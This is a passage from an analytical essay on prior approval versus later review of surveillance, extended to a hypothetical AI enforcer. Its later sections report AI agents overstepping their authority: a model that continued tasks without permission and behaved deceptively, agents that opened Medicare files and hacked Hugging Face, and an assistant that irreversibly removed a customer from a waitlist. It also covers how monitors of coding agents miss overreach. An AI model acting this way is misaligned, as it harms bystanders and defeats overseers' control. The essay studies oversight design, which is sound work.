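Prior review can also fail because of what the service does after a sound decision. In 2019 the TIB let the AIVD acquire a large dataset by hacking because the AIVD promised to use it for only a few investigations and to destroy whatever was clearly irrelevant to them. In 2022 it emerged that the AIVD had interpreted one of those investigations far more broadly than the TIB had thought possible, and so had kept much more data. The same year, the MIVD used a method that the TIB had ruled unlawful earlier in the same operation. Somebody with access to the service's systems therefore has to check that it keeps to the conditions the prior reviewer sets.

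The CTIVD can also examine conduct for which nobody requests approval. After the police arrested two people who worked for the national counterterrorism coordinator on suspicion of leaking state secrets, the CTIVD investigated how the services had dealt with that office. In 2025 it reported three unlawful acts by the AIVD. The AIVD had shared personal data by word of mouth outside the legal rules, recorded this only four years later, and failed to check routinely whether people with access to international secrets held the right certificate. The TIB did not rule on any of this, because its job is to approve particular uses of particular powers.

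Later review can also clear a service. In February 2026 the CTIVD published an investigation into whether the services had targeted critics of the government's pandemic policy. It found that the services had never investigated anyone merely for criticism and had good grounds in the cases they did investigate.

For most of its work, however, the CTIVD can only persuade. From December 2023 it told the services that some of their cybersecurity partnerships with companies had no legal basis. The ministers disagreed, and in February 2025 the CTIVD took the matter to parliament. A refusal by the TIB would have stopped the partnerships at once, but at the end of 2025 the services were still drafting policy rules for them.

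The CTIVD also learns little about secret surveillance from complaints. It received 69 in 2025 and declined to take up 58, mostly because they weren't about the services or the complainant hadn't yet gone to the minister. It decided six and upheld all of them at least in part. But the complaints about the MIVD were mainly about slow security vetting, which people notice because they are waiting for a job. People who suspect the AIVD of spying on them are typically told they may assume it isn't using its powers against them if they know they do nothing that endangers national security.

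### The 2024 law and the speed of review

The services complained that the 2017 law hampered them, above all in cyber operations, where they wanted more speed and flexibility. In 2025 the TIB decided about 96% of requests within a week of the minister's permission, which isn't slow by the standards of most courts. But a hacker can move to another server in an afternoon, and a service that needs a new approval to follow him may lose track of him.

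In urgent cases, the minister can give permission orally and the service can start immediately. The service must then put the request in writing "without delay", and the TIB rules on it. If the TIB finds the permission unlawful, the service must destroy what it collected. The services used this procedure 193 times in 2023 and 199 times in 2024.

The law sets no number of days for the written request, and the AIVD took advantage of that. In July 2024 the TIB and the CTIVD protested that more than half of the AIVD's oral permissions had taken over ten days to reach even the minister in writing. In 2024 the TIB also found 14 cases in which the service had known of the need too long to claim urgency. In one, the AIVD withdrew a request after the TIB asked questions and later resubmitted it as urgent, giving reasons that didn't fit what the TIB already knew. The TIB ordered the AIVD to destroy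 the results.

After the protest the services usually sent their urgent requests promptly, and their use of the procedure fell to 2.9% of requests in 2025. The TIB found only four misuses that year and attached no consequences to them. In September 2025 the minister replied to the protest that it was hard to define "without delay" for so many different situations, which is a good reason to write a numerical time limit into the law.

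Parliament responded to the wider complaint with a temporary law that took effect on 1 July 2024 and lasts four years. It covers investigations of countries with an offensive cyber programme, mainly Russia and China. For those cases it moved several checks from the TIB to the CTIVD:

- The head of a service can approve the exploration of a computer system before a hack, without a ruling from the TIB.
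- A service that already has permission to hack or tap a target can add new identifiers for that target without a new request.
- The CTIVD supervises these steps, and the technical risks of a hack, while the operation is running. It can order the service to stop or to destroy data.
- Ministers can appeal to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, against a binding ruling by either body.

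Following rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, the law also now requires the services to get the TIB's approval before collecting real-time data on a person's contacts and location.

The new arrangement started badly because the later reviewer, the CTIVD, lacked office space and staff. It could not supervise everything it was supposed to until October 2025, fifteen months after the law took effect (CTIVD, 2025). One power, automated analysis of intercepted data, was still unused because the services and their reviewers disagreed about the rules. The TIB had insisted that it would assess requests under the law only if the CTIVD could supervise the operations that followed. In 2025 the TIB received only 70 such requests, 1.5% of the total, and refused three.

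In December 2025 the interior and defence ministers reported in *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (Rijkaart and Brekelmans, 2025) that the parts of the law in use had made the services faster and more flexible, but that it was too early to say whether the law had achieved its aims. Their evidence came from interviews inside the services, which had wanted the law. The TIB (2025) could compare the results that the services reported when they renewed their hacking operations, and it saw no significant extra yield.

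After two months of full supervision, the CTIVD had not issued a binding ruling that an act was unlawful. It said that conversations had been enough, and that its power to stop an operation had given those conversations more weight. That is plausible, but two months without a ruling is weak evidence of how many violations there were.

Because the minister can now appeal, the TIB has to cover every legal point in its rulings, where it used to explain only what was wrong with a request. A few rulings have taken more than four weeks, and the ministers want a statutory deadline. But the one appeal so far did correct a mistake. In May 2025 the Council of State annulled a refusal because the TIB had misunderstood what the minister had permitted and how the MIVD would reduce the data.

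In another case, the TIB expected to refuse the renewal of an operation that had run for years. To keep an appeal from interrupting the operation, it suggested that the service also apply under the old law, and then approved that request. This kept a valuable operation going, and the TIB was open about it. But a reviewer that helps an applicant find a lawful route has an interest in believing that the route is sound, so an enforcer's reviewers should let somebody else check such cases.

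The government plans to merge the two bodies in a new law, expected in 2028. Both bodies support this because a single supervisor could use what it learns from overseeing current operations when it judges new requests. But the merged body would sometimes have to criticise operations it had approved. The CTIVD says foreign supervisors have found ways to organise their work to prevent bias, and Britain has some experience of this.

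### The British double lock

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a British minister who wants to issue a warrant for interception or hacking normally needs the approval of a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge. This arrangement is called the "double lock". The Commissioner reviews the minister's conclusion that the warrant is necessary and proportionate, using the principles a court applies when someone challenges a government decision. If the Commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the Commissioners' office, to decide. Inspectors from the same office later visit the agencies and examine how they used their warrants.

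In an urgent case the minister can issue the warrant alone, but a Judicial Commissioner must decide whether to approve it by the end of the third working day after the minister issues it. If the Commissioner refuses, the warrant ends, and the Commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it obtained. The British deadline applies to the decision itself, so it avoids both the vagueness of the Dutch rule and the gap in the EU's rule on facial recognition.

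The double lock still depends on what the applicant tells the judge. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, admitted to the Commissioner's office that it had serious problems storing and deleting intercepted material. Inspectors then visited MI5. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court for complaints about surveillance, ruled that MI5 had broken the rules for years and hadn't properly informed the people who approved its warrants. But the tribunal declined to cancel the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the data.

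The British and Dutch omissions resemble the FBI's in the Carter Page case. There are too few of them to show how often an applicant hides something, and we know about them because somebody eventually disclosed them or had the power to look.

### Whether later review can replace prior approval

The European Court of Human Rights has had to decide whether a country may do without independent prior approval if its later review is good enough. In *Kennedy v. United Kingdom* (2010), it accepted the old British system, in which a minister alone approved warrants to intercept a particular person's communications. The court gave great weight to the Tribunal, because anyone who suspected they were under surveillance could complain there, even if no one had notified them.

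*Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016) concerned a law that let the justice minister approve secret surveillance by an anti-terrorism police unit. The Court found that the law violated the right to privacy. It said that, as a rule, an independent body, normally a judge, should control such surveillance. Prior approval by that body wasn't absolutely required, because extensive judicial review afterwards could make up for its absence, but Hungary had no such review. The Court also accepted that in extreme urgency someone other than a judge might approve surveillance first, provided that a review followed.

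The Court was stricter about bulk interception in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021). A minister had approved the British programme, which collected communications on a large scale and then searched them. The Court required independent approval when the authorities first define the purpose and scope, supervision during the operation, and independent review afterwards. It praised the British supervisor and the Tribunal, but held that they couldn't make up for the lack of independent approval and for other gaps in how the agencies chose their search terms. The double lock had already replaced this system by the time of the judgment.

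These rulings set the minimum a state must provide and don't show which check prevents more abuse. The difference between them still makes sense. A targeted wiretap affects a few people, and one of them may suspect it and complain. Bulk collection reaches a great many people who have no particular reason to suspect anything, so a complaints court is unlikely to hear from them.

An enforcer should need independent approval before reading the post of all 2,000 members of the settlement, because it would be in much the same position as the British agencies. Good later review might be enough for watching one elder, but only if he could ask the reviewers to investigate without first proving that the enforcer was watching him.

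## What changes when the applicant is an AI

The Dutch TIB ruled on 4,615 requests in 2025, or about 18 each working day. Officials had to write each request, which limited the number. An AI enforcer watching thousands of communities could write that many in an afternoon.

### More requests than people can read

Suppose the enforcer sends 1,000 requests a day. If each takes three minutes to read, roughly what a Utah judge spends on a warrant, seven people working eight-hour days could read them all. If each takes an hour, the work requires 125 people a day, or a staff of 175 if requests also arrive at weekends and reviewers work five days a week. With only 100 reviewers on duty, the backlog would grow by 200 requests a day. After a month, a new request would wait more than a week, and the easiest way for reviewers to catch up would be to read faster.

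The number could go well above 1,000. Kolt points out that officials today detect and punish only some breaches of the law, because their time and attention are limited. AI agents working at superhuman speed could make "perfect enforcement" possible, finding and penalising even the most minor breach. Kolt thinks this would probably make things worse. People could no longer resist an unjust law by disobeying it, and might face a penalty before they could challenge a law in court. A community that thinks the enforcer has misread one of the shared limits would be in the same position, so the delay caused by a slow reviewer does some good in itself.

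A framework could deliberately cap the number of requests. If reviewers accept 100 a day and spend an hour on each, 13 reviewers are enough. But the enforcer would then choose which 100 to submit, and it might leave out the case of the woman in the settlement. The reviewers would also need to see the cases it left out.

### How people respond when an agent keeps asking

Programmers already deal with a stream of requests from an AI. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has traditionally asked its user before it runs a command or changes a file. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone proves no more here than it did in Utah.

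The company also ran a test with planted flaws. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not have run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers who met the command early in a session refused about 17% of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more requests refused about 5% of the time. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that the software let through, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

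Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with the automatic check, which it made the default for most subscribers in August 2026. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. A magistrate whose whole job is to check requests should do better than 13.6%. The decline during a session is harder to discount, because the early and late testers worked under the same conditions.

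Users pay more attention to plans. Anthropic found that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Many of those rejections may be matters of taste, but people can hardly object to a plan they haven't read. This suggests that an enforcer should make one request for the whole search of the settlement instead of one for each room. Something else would then have to check that the investigators follow the plan.

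People who get too many approval requests also turn them off. In the same figures, 62% of users had bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Each of these choices approves a small programme of actions without setting any rules for it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. But users also interrupt it more as they gain experience, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), up from 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching, and argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters.

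The figures only partly support that reading. People most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), so most interruptions probably had little to do with preventing harm. People were also less involved in harder work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones.

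Watching helps only if the watcher can act in time. Someone watching the search of the settlement could stop investigators on their way into the school. But if the enforcer's software read 2,000 people's letters, it might finish before the watcher had opened the first one.

High stakes may not slow people down either. In April 2024, six intelligence officers told the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call about Lavender, a system that they said marked people in Gaza as militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to verify each target independently.

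The officers were anonymous, and outsiders can't test either account. But the army's statement describes what its rules require, while the officers described what they did. If they were right, the check would have missed nearly all the system's mistakes, since most wrongly marked people would also have been men. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 1,000 requests in under six hours.

### Letting software read first

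The automatic check in Claude Code suggests a way to give people fewer files and more time for each. A quick first stage flags actions, and a slower second stage looks again at only those. Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding the second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

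A reviewing body might want to use only the first stage and have people do the second. Suppose 50 of the day's 1,000 requests are unfounded and the software is as accurate as in Anthropic's test. It flags about 47 of those 50 and about 81 of the 950 sound ones. People then read 128 files for an hour each, which takes 16 reviewers instead of 125, and about three unfounded requests get through without a person reading them.

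Those error rates come from computer commands, and nobody knows how well software would judge whether a settlement is holding its members. Somebody other than the enforcer's developer would also have to build the filter, or the filter and the enforcer might make the same mistakes. The reviewers should read a random sample of the unflagged files every day to find out what the filter misses.

### Files that read well when they are wrong

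Magistrates can sometimes tell that an officer has little evidence because the affidavit is vague or full of stock phrases. But an AI enforcer's request may be as clear and specific when its evidence is weak as when it is strong.

In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuading a reviewer who has the original documents and an hour to read them is a different and probably harder task. But a reviewer who relies on the quality of the argument could approve unfounded requests as readily as sound ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 requests are unfounded and the reviewer finds 90% of both the sound and the unfounded files convincing. He approves 45 unfounded requests and 855 sound ones,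 so 5% of his approvals are unfounded, the same share as among all the requests.

Anthropic dealt with this problem by hiding the agent's explanations from the automatic check, which gets only what the user asked for and what the agent is trying to do. When the engineers also included the agent's messages and the results of earlier actions, the check did worse on cases where the agent overreached. They think a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's own framing. However, without the fuller record, the check can't always distinguish details the agent found from ones it made up.

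The settlement's reviewers would need some reasons, because they have to decide whether the evidence justifies a search. But they could look at the satellite images, the departure figures and the woman's message and write down a provisional view before reading the enforcer's argument. Over many cases, they could see how often the argument changed their minds and whether the searches then proved it right. They would still need the enforcer's underlying records to catch omissions like those in the Carter Page applications.

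### Staying within the approval

A warrant for the gatehouse protects the rest of the settlement only if the investigators stay there. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gave a reason to doubt that an AI agent would stay within such a limit.

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model didn't meet the company's standard for staying within its scope and authorization, or for telling users clearly what work it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that could be unsafe. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour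 than in the previous model.

The new model was also less likely to give up when a task became hard, and Jain described a trade-off between the two qualities. The same trade-off would apply to an enforcer. A system that keeps looking until it finds the woman who wrote the message is more useful to her, but it is also more likely to open a door that the warrant doesn't mention.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had described the previous model as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorized scope. So an update can make a model worse at this, and a framework would have to test each new version of its enforcer before letting it use warrants. European law may point the same way. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the essential requirements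 of the EU's AI Act.

An agent can also overstep because it reads an instruction too broadly. Anthropic found that when the automatic check in Claude Code let a dangerous action through, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed set of code changes, and the check treated that as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. An instruction to "find out whether members can leave" could easily be misread in the same way. Particularity therefore matters at least as much for an AI as for a police officer.

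Designers can also put the limits outside the agent. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and argue that a system should check an agent's authority every time it tries to use an outside tool or open a file, rather than rely on a broad permission given at the start. In the settlement, the computer that stores the records could release the gate log and refuse the school register, whatever the enforcer had decided it needed, whereas a warrant can't physically stop a police officer who is already inside a house from searching beyond its terms.

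They found that current systems still have two main gaps, the lack of such checks and the lack of limits on the combined effect of many small permitted actions. The enforcer might ask separately for a power reading, a purchase record and a list of phone calls, with good grounds each time. After 200 such requests, it could know as much about the settlement as it would have learned from a search that no reviewer would have approved.

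### Acts that come to light late

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later, and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The emergency rules that give officials 24 hours or seven days to seek approval would be no use here, because nobody can apply for approval of an act they don't know about.

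It took less time to discover a larger incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI didn't notice for a week. By then the attack had been contained and the FBI alerted. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reports that the Australian government and the United Nations later found that OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive methods on their websites.

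In November the State of California sued OpenAI, claiming that the company developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). The court has not yet ruled on the claim.

These agents acted without permission, whereas an enforcer would have a mandate and, presumably, closer supervision. But its operators could be just as slow to notice a mistake. The settlement's members would notice a raid, but they might never learn that software had read their records. The systems that hold the records would have to alert the reviewers without relying on the enforcer or the company that runs it.

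### Where an AI is easier to check

Some problems with human applicants would be much smaller with an AI. An AI can fill in the same form every time, however many requests it makes. Surapani and colleagues list what a record of an agent's action should contain, and their list would also suit a request from the enforcer.

| Part of the record | Possible entry for the settlement |
|---|---|
| Whose authority, and through whom | The framework's communities, the enforcer, a named team of investigators |
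| Operation | Copy a document |
| Target | The log in the gatehouse |
| Details | Entries from the last eighteen months |
| Scope | Finding out whether members can leave |
| Time | One visit, within two days of approval |
| Evidence | Satellite images, departure figures, the woman's message |

Software could check in seconds that every statement in a request has a supporting document, as the FBI's Woods Procedures were meant to do, but it wouldn't notice if the enforcer had left out a relevant fact. With a large volume of requests, a single month's searches might be enough to show whether the enforcer's probabilities were too high, while a police officer might not make enough searches in a whole career.

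An AI can also log everything it does, though the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra are another reason to keep that log on machines the AI doesn't control.

Finally, an AI enforcer needn't hurry. It has no shift to finish and no promotion to earn, so it can put the same request to any reviewer and wait for the answer, whereas some Utah officers hold an application back until a friendlier judge comes on shift. There is some evidence that current agents stop to ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked its users for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, though the company warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes didn't stop at all, so a framework would also have to test whether an AI will stop and wait.

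The drawback of patience is that an AI loses almost nothing when a reviewer says no, so it has less reason than the police to screen its own requests. A rule in Claude Code could help. If the automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the software goes back to asking the user. A framework could likewise stop the enforcer from making more requests about a community after a few refusals, until its human operators had found out why it kept asking.

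### Acts that nobody can reverse

In August 2026 an AI assistant was trying to get its user into gym classes in Australia. It changed the booking system without approval, took another customer off a waiting list, and couldn't undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, used the case to warn that agents may reach a goal in ways the user never approved. The customer could learn from a later review what had happened, but the class might be over by then.

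Blycha and colleagues think the law needs to act earlier. They write that courts deal with what agents do "slowly, retrospectively", and they propose applying the rules at the time of each act. A register would tie every agent to a responsible person or company, which could withdraw the agent's authority. Software would check each act against legal rules written in a form it can apply. Because agents have already taken unauthorised actions that nobody could reverse, Blycha and colleagues argue that no responsible director or official could deploy one without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it.

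This is a good argument against relying on later review alone. But the software would apply judgments that somebody wrote in advance, so, as with programme approval, it could apply a sound rule to the wrong facts. The paper also lists testing the system in practice as an open question. Surapani and colleagues would keep the later check as well. They want people to be able to trace an agent's action to whoever authorized it, limit it to what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably allow all three.

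Today's AI agents may take so few irreversible actions that people could check each one. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, eight of the enforcer's 1,000 daily requests would be irreversible, and one reviewer could spend an hour on each. But almost half of the actions in Anthropic's sample were in software engineering, where people usually keep earlier versions of their work. An enforcer can't undo reading a family's letters or taking a child out of the settlement, so its share of irreversible actions would be much higher.

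## Which interventions need approval first

Economists have long argued over whether to control a risky activity with rules that apply beforehand or with liability for the harm it does. They had factories, drugs and falling trees in mind, but the same reasoning can help sort an AI enforcer's interventions into those that need approval first and those that need only later review.

### Rules beforehand and liability afterwards

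Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) gives four factors that should decide the choice between regulation beforehand and liability afterwards: who knows more about the risk, whether whoever causes the harm could pay for it, how likely a lawsuit is, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well when someone fells a tree in his garden, because he knows better than any official where it might land and his neighbour knows whom to sue. It works badly for a factory whose fumes may cause cancer in twenty years, because the victims can't easily tell what made them ill.

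Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expressed this mathematically. In his model, a firm that could be sued decides how much care to take by multiplying the harm it could cause, or its assets if they are smaller, by the chance of a lawsuit. A firm that could do $100,000 of damage, owns $60,000 and has a 50% chance of being sued therefore takes as much care as if the damage were $30,000. A regulator can demand more care but doesn't know each firm's circumstances, so it sets one standard, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous.

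Shavell worked through an example in which firms could do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. When firms had $70,000 in assets and faced a 65% chance of a lawsuit, liability alone beat regulation alone, but using both was best. With both, the required spending on care could fall from about $86 to $76, because liability led the more dangerous firms to spend more than the minimum. When firms had $60,000 in assets and faced a 50% chance of a lawsuit, regulation alone did best and liability added nothing.

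An enforcer's operators would have a weaker case for acting without prior approval if the people they harmed didn't find out, or if no payment could make up for the harm. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* studies accidents that kill or seriously injure people, where compensation can only be partial, and finds that combining prior rules with liability may be best.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a different weakness in liability. They cite earlier critics, including Wittman (1977), but base their own model on firms' uncertainty about how much care a court will later require. Firms that are very unsure take too little care, so a minimum standard set beforehand helps. When firms are only slightly unsure, they may take too much care to be safe, and a prior standard makes that worse. Ewerhart and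 Schmitz (1998), commenting on the 1990 journal version, added a mild assumption to complete the argument.

Bar-Gill and Friedman use police searches to explain why great uncertainty makes people careless. Suppose officers can take between zero and ten units of care. If a court might require anything from four to six, an officer who goes from four to five cuts his chance of breaking the rule by 50 percentage points. If it might require anything from one to nine, the same effort cuts the chance by only 12.5 points, and he may not bother. An enforcer's operators would have similarly little reason to take care if reviewers ruled unpredictably. If the rulings were fairly predictable, the operators might become too cautious and leave captives where they were.

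Shavell's regulator sets one standard for everyone, which is closer to approving a whole programme than to issuing a warrant. A reviewer who approves each search can consider the particular community but has to read every request, so prior approval has to be compared with later review request by request.

### When approval is worth its cost

We can compare a framework that only reviews interventions afterwards with one that also requires approval first. The letters below apply only to this comparison; earlier, *p* was the probability that the settlement was holding people.

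- *p* is the share of requests that are unfounded, and *d* is the share of those that the reviewer refuses.
- *H* is the harm of an unfounded intervention.
- *q* is the chance that later review catches it, and *r* is the share of the harm that the review then undoes.
- *B* is the average benefit of a sound intervention, counting the sound ones that find nothing.
- *f* is the share of sound requests that the reviewer wrongly refuses, and *δ* is the share of *B* that delay destroys in the others.
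- *c* is the cost of the reviewer's work on one request.

With later review alone, an unfounded intervention does *H*(1 − *qr*) of lasting harm on average. Prior authorization prevents a share *d* of these interventions, so it saves *p·d·H*(1 − *qr*) per request. It also has a price. A share 1 − *p* of requests are sound, and the framework loses the whole benefit of those the reviewer refuses and part of the benefit of the rest. Adding prior authorization therefore pays when

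*p·d·H*·(1 − *qr*) > (1 − *p*)·*B*·[*f* + (1 − *f*)*δ*] + *c*

Suppose 5% of requests are unfounded, an unfounded intervention does 100 units of harm, and a sound one does 20 units of good. The reviewer refuses 1% of sound requests, delay reduces the benefit by 2%, later review undoes half of the harm on average (*qr* = 0.5), and the reviewer's time is free. The left side is 2.5*d* and the right side is about 0.57, so the reviewer must refuse at least 23% of unfounded requests to do more good than harm. If nothing can be undone, 11% is enough. If delay reduces the benefit by 30%, the right side rises to about 5.8, and even a reviewer who caught every unfounded request would do more harm than good.

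The table gives the smallest share of unfounded requests that the reviewer must refuse, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Benefit lost to delay | Review undoes nothing | Review undoes half | Review undoes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 8% | 38% |
| 2% | 11% | 23% | No reviewer is good enough |
| 10% | 41% | 83% | No reviewer is good enough |
| 30% | No reviewer is good enough | No reviewer is good enough | No reviewer is good enough |

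The careful reviewer in the earlier example, who catches 80%, meets every achievable requirement in the table except 83%. The testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If they also refused only 1% of sound requests, a figure the study didn't report, they would meet the 11% requirement but not the 23% one. The table's inputs are all invented, and nobody knows how often an AI enforcer would make unfounded requests, so the table is more useful for showing which factors matter than for setting a policy.

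The reviewer's time isn't free. In the original example, the careful reviewer saves about 1.4 per request before her pay is counted, so her review is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 7% of the benefit of a sound intervention. Later review can be cheaper because it can wait until something has gone wrong. Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) treats this as a built-in advantage. But an enforcer's reviewers would lose some of that saving, because they would also have to audit cases nobody had complained about.

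The inequality leaves out requests that the enforcer drops because it expects a refusal. If a strict reviewer leads the enforcer to drop 45 of its 50 unfounded requests and refuses four of the remaining five, she prevents 49 of the 50. *d* should therefore include the unfounded requests that the enforcer drops for this reason, and *f* should include the sound ones.

The inequality also assumes that approving an act doesn't change how well people review it later. US courts often treat a judge's signature as a reason to protect the officers who relied on it. If later review undoes half of the harm of an unapproved intervention but only 30% of the harm of an approved one, the reviewer in the original example has to refuse 45% of unfounded requests instead of 23%. If approval ended later review, she would have to refuse 61%, and a careless reviewer would leave people worse off than if nobody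 had reviewed the request.

Prior approval should arguably give an enforcer's operators some protection from liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that courts make mistakes and that fear of unpredictable lawsuits discourages useful activity. They conclude that meeting a prior standard should sometimes rule out liability entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty. An enforcer's operators could also become timid, because they might gain little from a successful rescue and lose a great deal from a mistaken one. Reducing their penalty would deal with this, but it wouldn't justify refusing compensation to the settlement's members, who took no part in the approval.

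A written request can also improve later review, because it commits the enforcer to its reasons. If it raised the share of harm that later review undoes from 50% to 60%, a reviewer who refused only 4% of unfounded requests would be worth having. But the enforcer could get the same improvement by filing its reasons and acting without waiting for an answer. To improve on that alternative, the reviewer would have to refuse 28% of unfounded requests.

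### Objections that a low error rate doesn't answer

Suppose years of testing showed that only one in 10,000 of the enforcer's requests was unfounded. In the original example, prior authorization would then cause losses over a hundred times greater than those it prevented. The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom gives a reason to want a check anyway.

As Rost summarises it, Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, so you are unfree if someone can interfere with you arbitrarily, even if they never do. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree. An enforcer that could search the settlement whenever it judged best would dominate the settlement's members even if it never made a mistake, unless they had an effective way to contest and control what it did. Pettit thinks state coercion avoids domination only when citizens share control over it equally.

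Joseph Raz's account of authority, which Rost also describes, is more favourable to the enforcer. For Raz, an authority is legitimate if people who follow it act better on the reasons they already have. They need to judge its track record but not to understand how it reaches its decisions, so an enforcer that was right 9,999 times in 10,000 would have a strong claim to legitimacy. David Estlund replies to arguments of this kind that knowing better doesn't make someone the boss. The enforcer's track record would also be hard to judge here, because people inside a closed settlement can't easily check whether it was right about other closed settlements.

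Pettit's argument supports requiring approval first for irreversible acts, even by a very accurate enforcer, and leaves room for later review of the rest. If a court can cancel a fine and punish whoever imposed it wrongly, the members have some control even though the court acts afterward. When nobody can reverse an act, that control comes too late for the people the act affected. Drawing the reviewers by lot from all the communities would also give each community an equal share of control.

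Non-domination also counts against the settlement. The elders who took the woman's identity papers can interfere with her unchecked, which is domination by the same definition. Shutting the enforcer out altogether would leave her in the same position as the captives in Kukathas's Federation of Liberty.

An average can also hide her claim. If delay reduces the benefit of sound interventions by 2% on average, it might reduce the benefit of every rescue by 2%, or it might make no difference in 49 rescues and make the fiftieth come too late. The inequality treats these the same, but the woman in the fiftieth case could reasonably object that the framework had sacrificed her safety for the privacy of strangers. A framework can meet that objection only if it has an emergency exception that she can trigger, for example by getting word to the reviewers as well as to the enforcer.

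The community has a claim to be heard, even when hearing it wouldn't change the result. Rost cites Thomas Christiano's view that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. An enforcer that penalised the elders without asking about the fence would fail that test, even if it had correctly predicted everything they would say. The claim is weaker for a search that must stay secret, but the elders can still be heard immediately afterwards.

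### Buchanan and Keohane on preventive force

Military intervention raises the same question about timing, with much larger harms on both sides. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), published the year after the United States invaded Iraq, Buchanan and Keohane proposed a scheme that combines approval before an attack with penalties after it. The scheme covers preventive force, which they define as military action against a harm that is neither happening nor imminent.

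A state that wanted to act would have to sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree in advance to let an impartial body examine the action afterwards. That body would check whether the state's earlier statements were accurate and its action proportionate. If not, the state would face sanctions. States that opposed the action would face sanctions if the body found against them. If the Security Council blocked the action, the state could take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which would have its own checks before and after the action.

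Buchanan and Keohane expected powerful states to resist paying for their mistakes, so they suggested putting assets in escrow before the action starts, as the 1981 agreements that ended the US–Iran hostage crisis did. They also worried that an intervening state would veto the commission's findings, so they adapted a proposal from Thomas Franck. The Security Council would agree beforehand to treat votes on the commission's members, its report and any penalties as procedural votes, which are exempt from the veto.

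The operators of an AI enforcer could likewise put money in escrow before a search, and the framework could bar them from any vote on the findings. The UN Charter's rule on self-defence is a model to avoid. A state that uses force after an armed attack must report to the Security Council, but it reports on its own conduct, and the Charter sets no criteria for the report and no consequences if the Council finds fault with it.

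The penalties for those who said no would be harder to copy, though they seem fair, since people also die when a justified rescue is refused. Everyone learns whether the settlement was holding people if reviewers approve a search, but may never find out if they refuse. Mistaken approvals would therefore be penalised far more often than mistaken refusals, and reviewers who feared for their jobs would learn to refuse. Penalties would also weaken the independence that reviewers need. Buchanan and Keohane had governments in mind, which argue a case and vote in their own interest. In the settlement, the elders are closer to that role. If they told the reviewers that everyone was free to leave and the search found locked dormitories, the framework could penalise them for the false statement as well as for the captivity.

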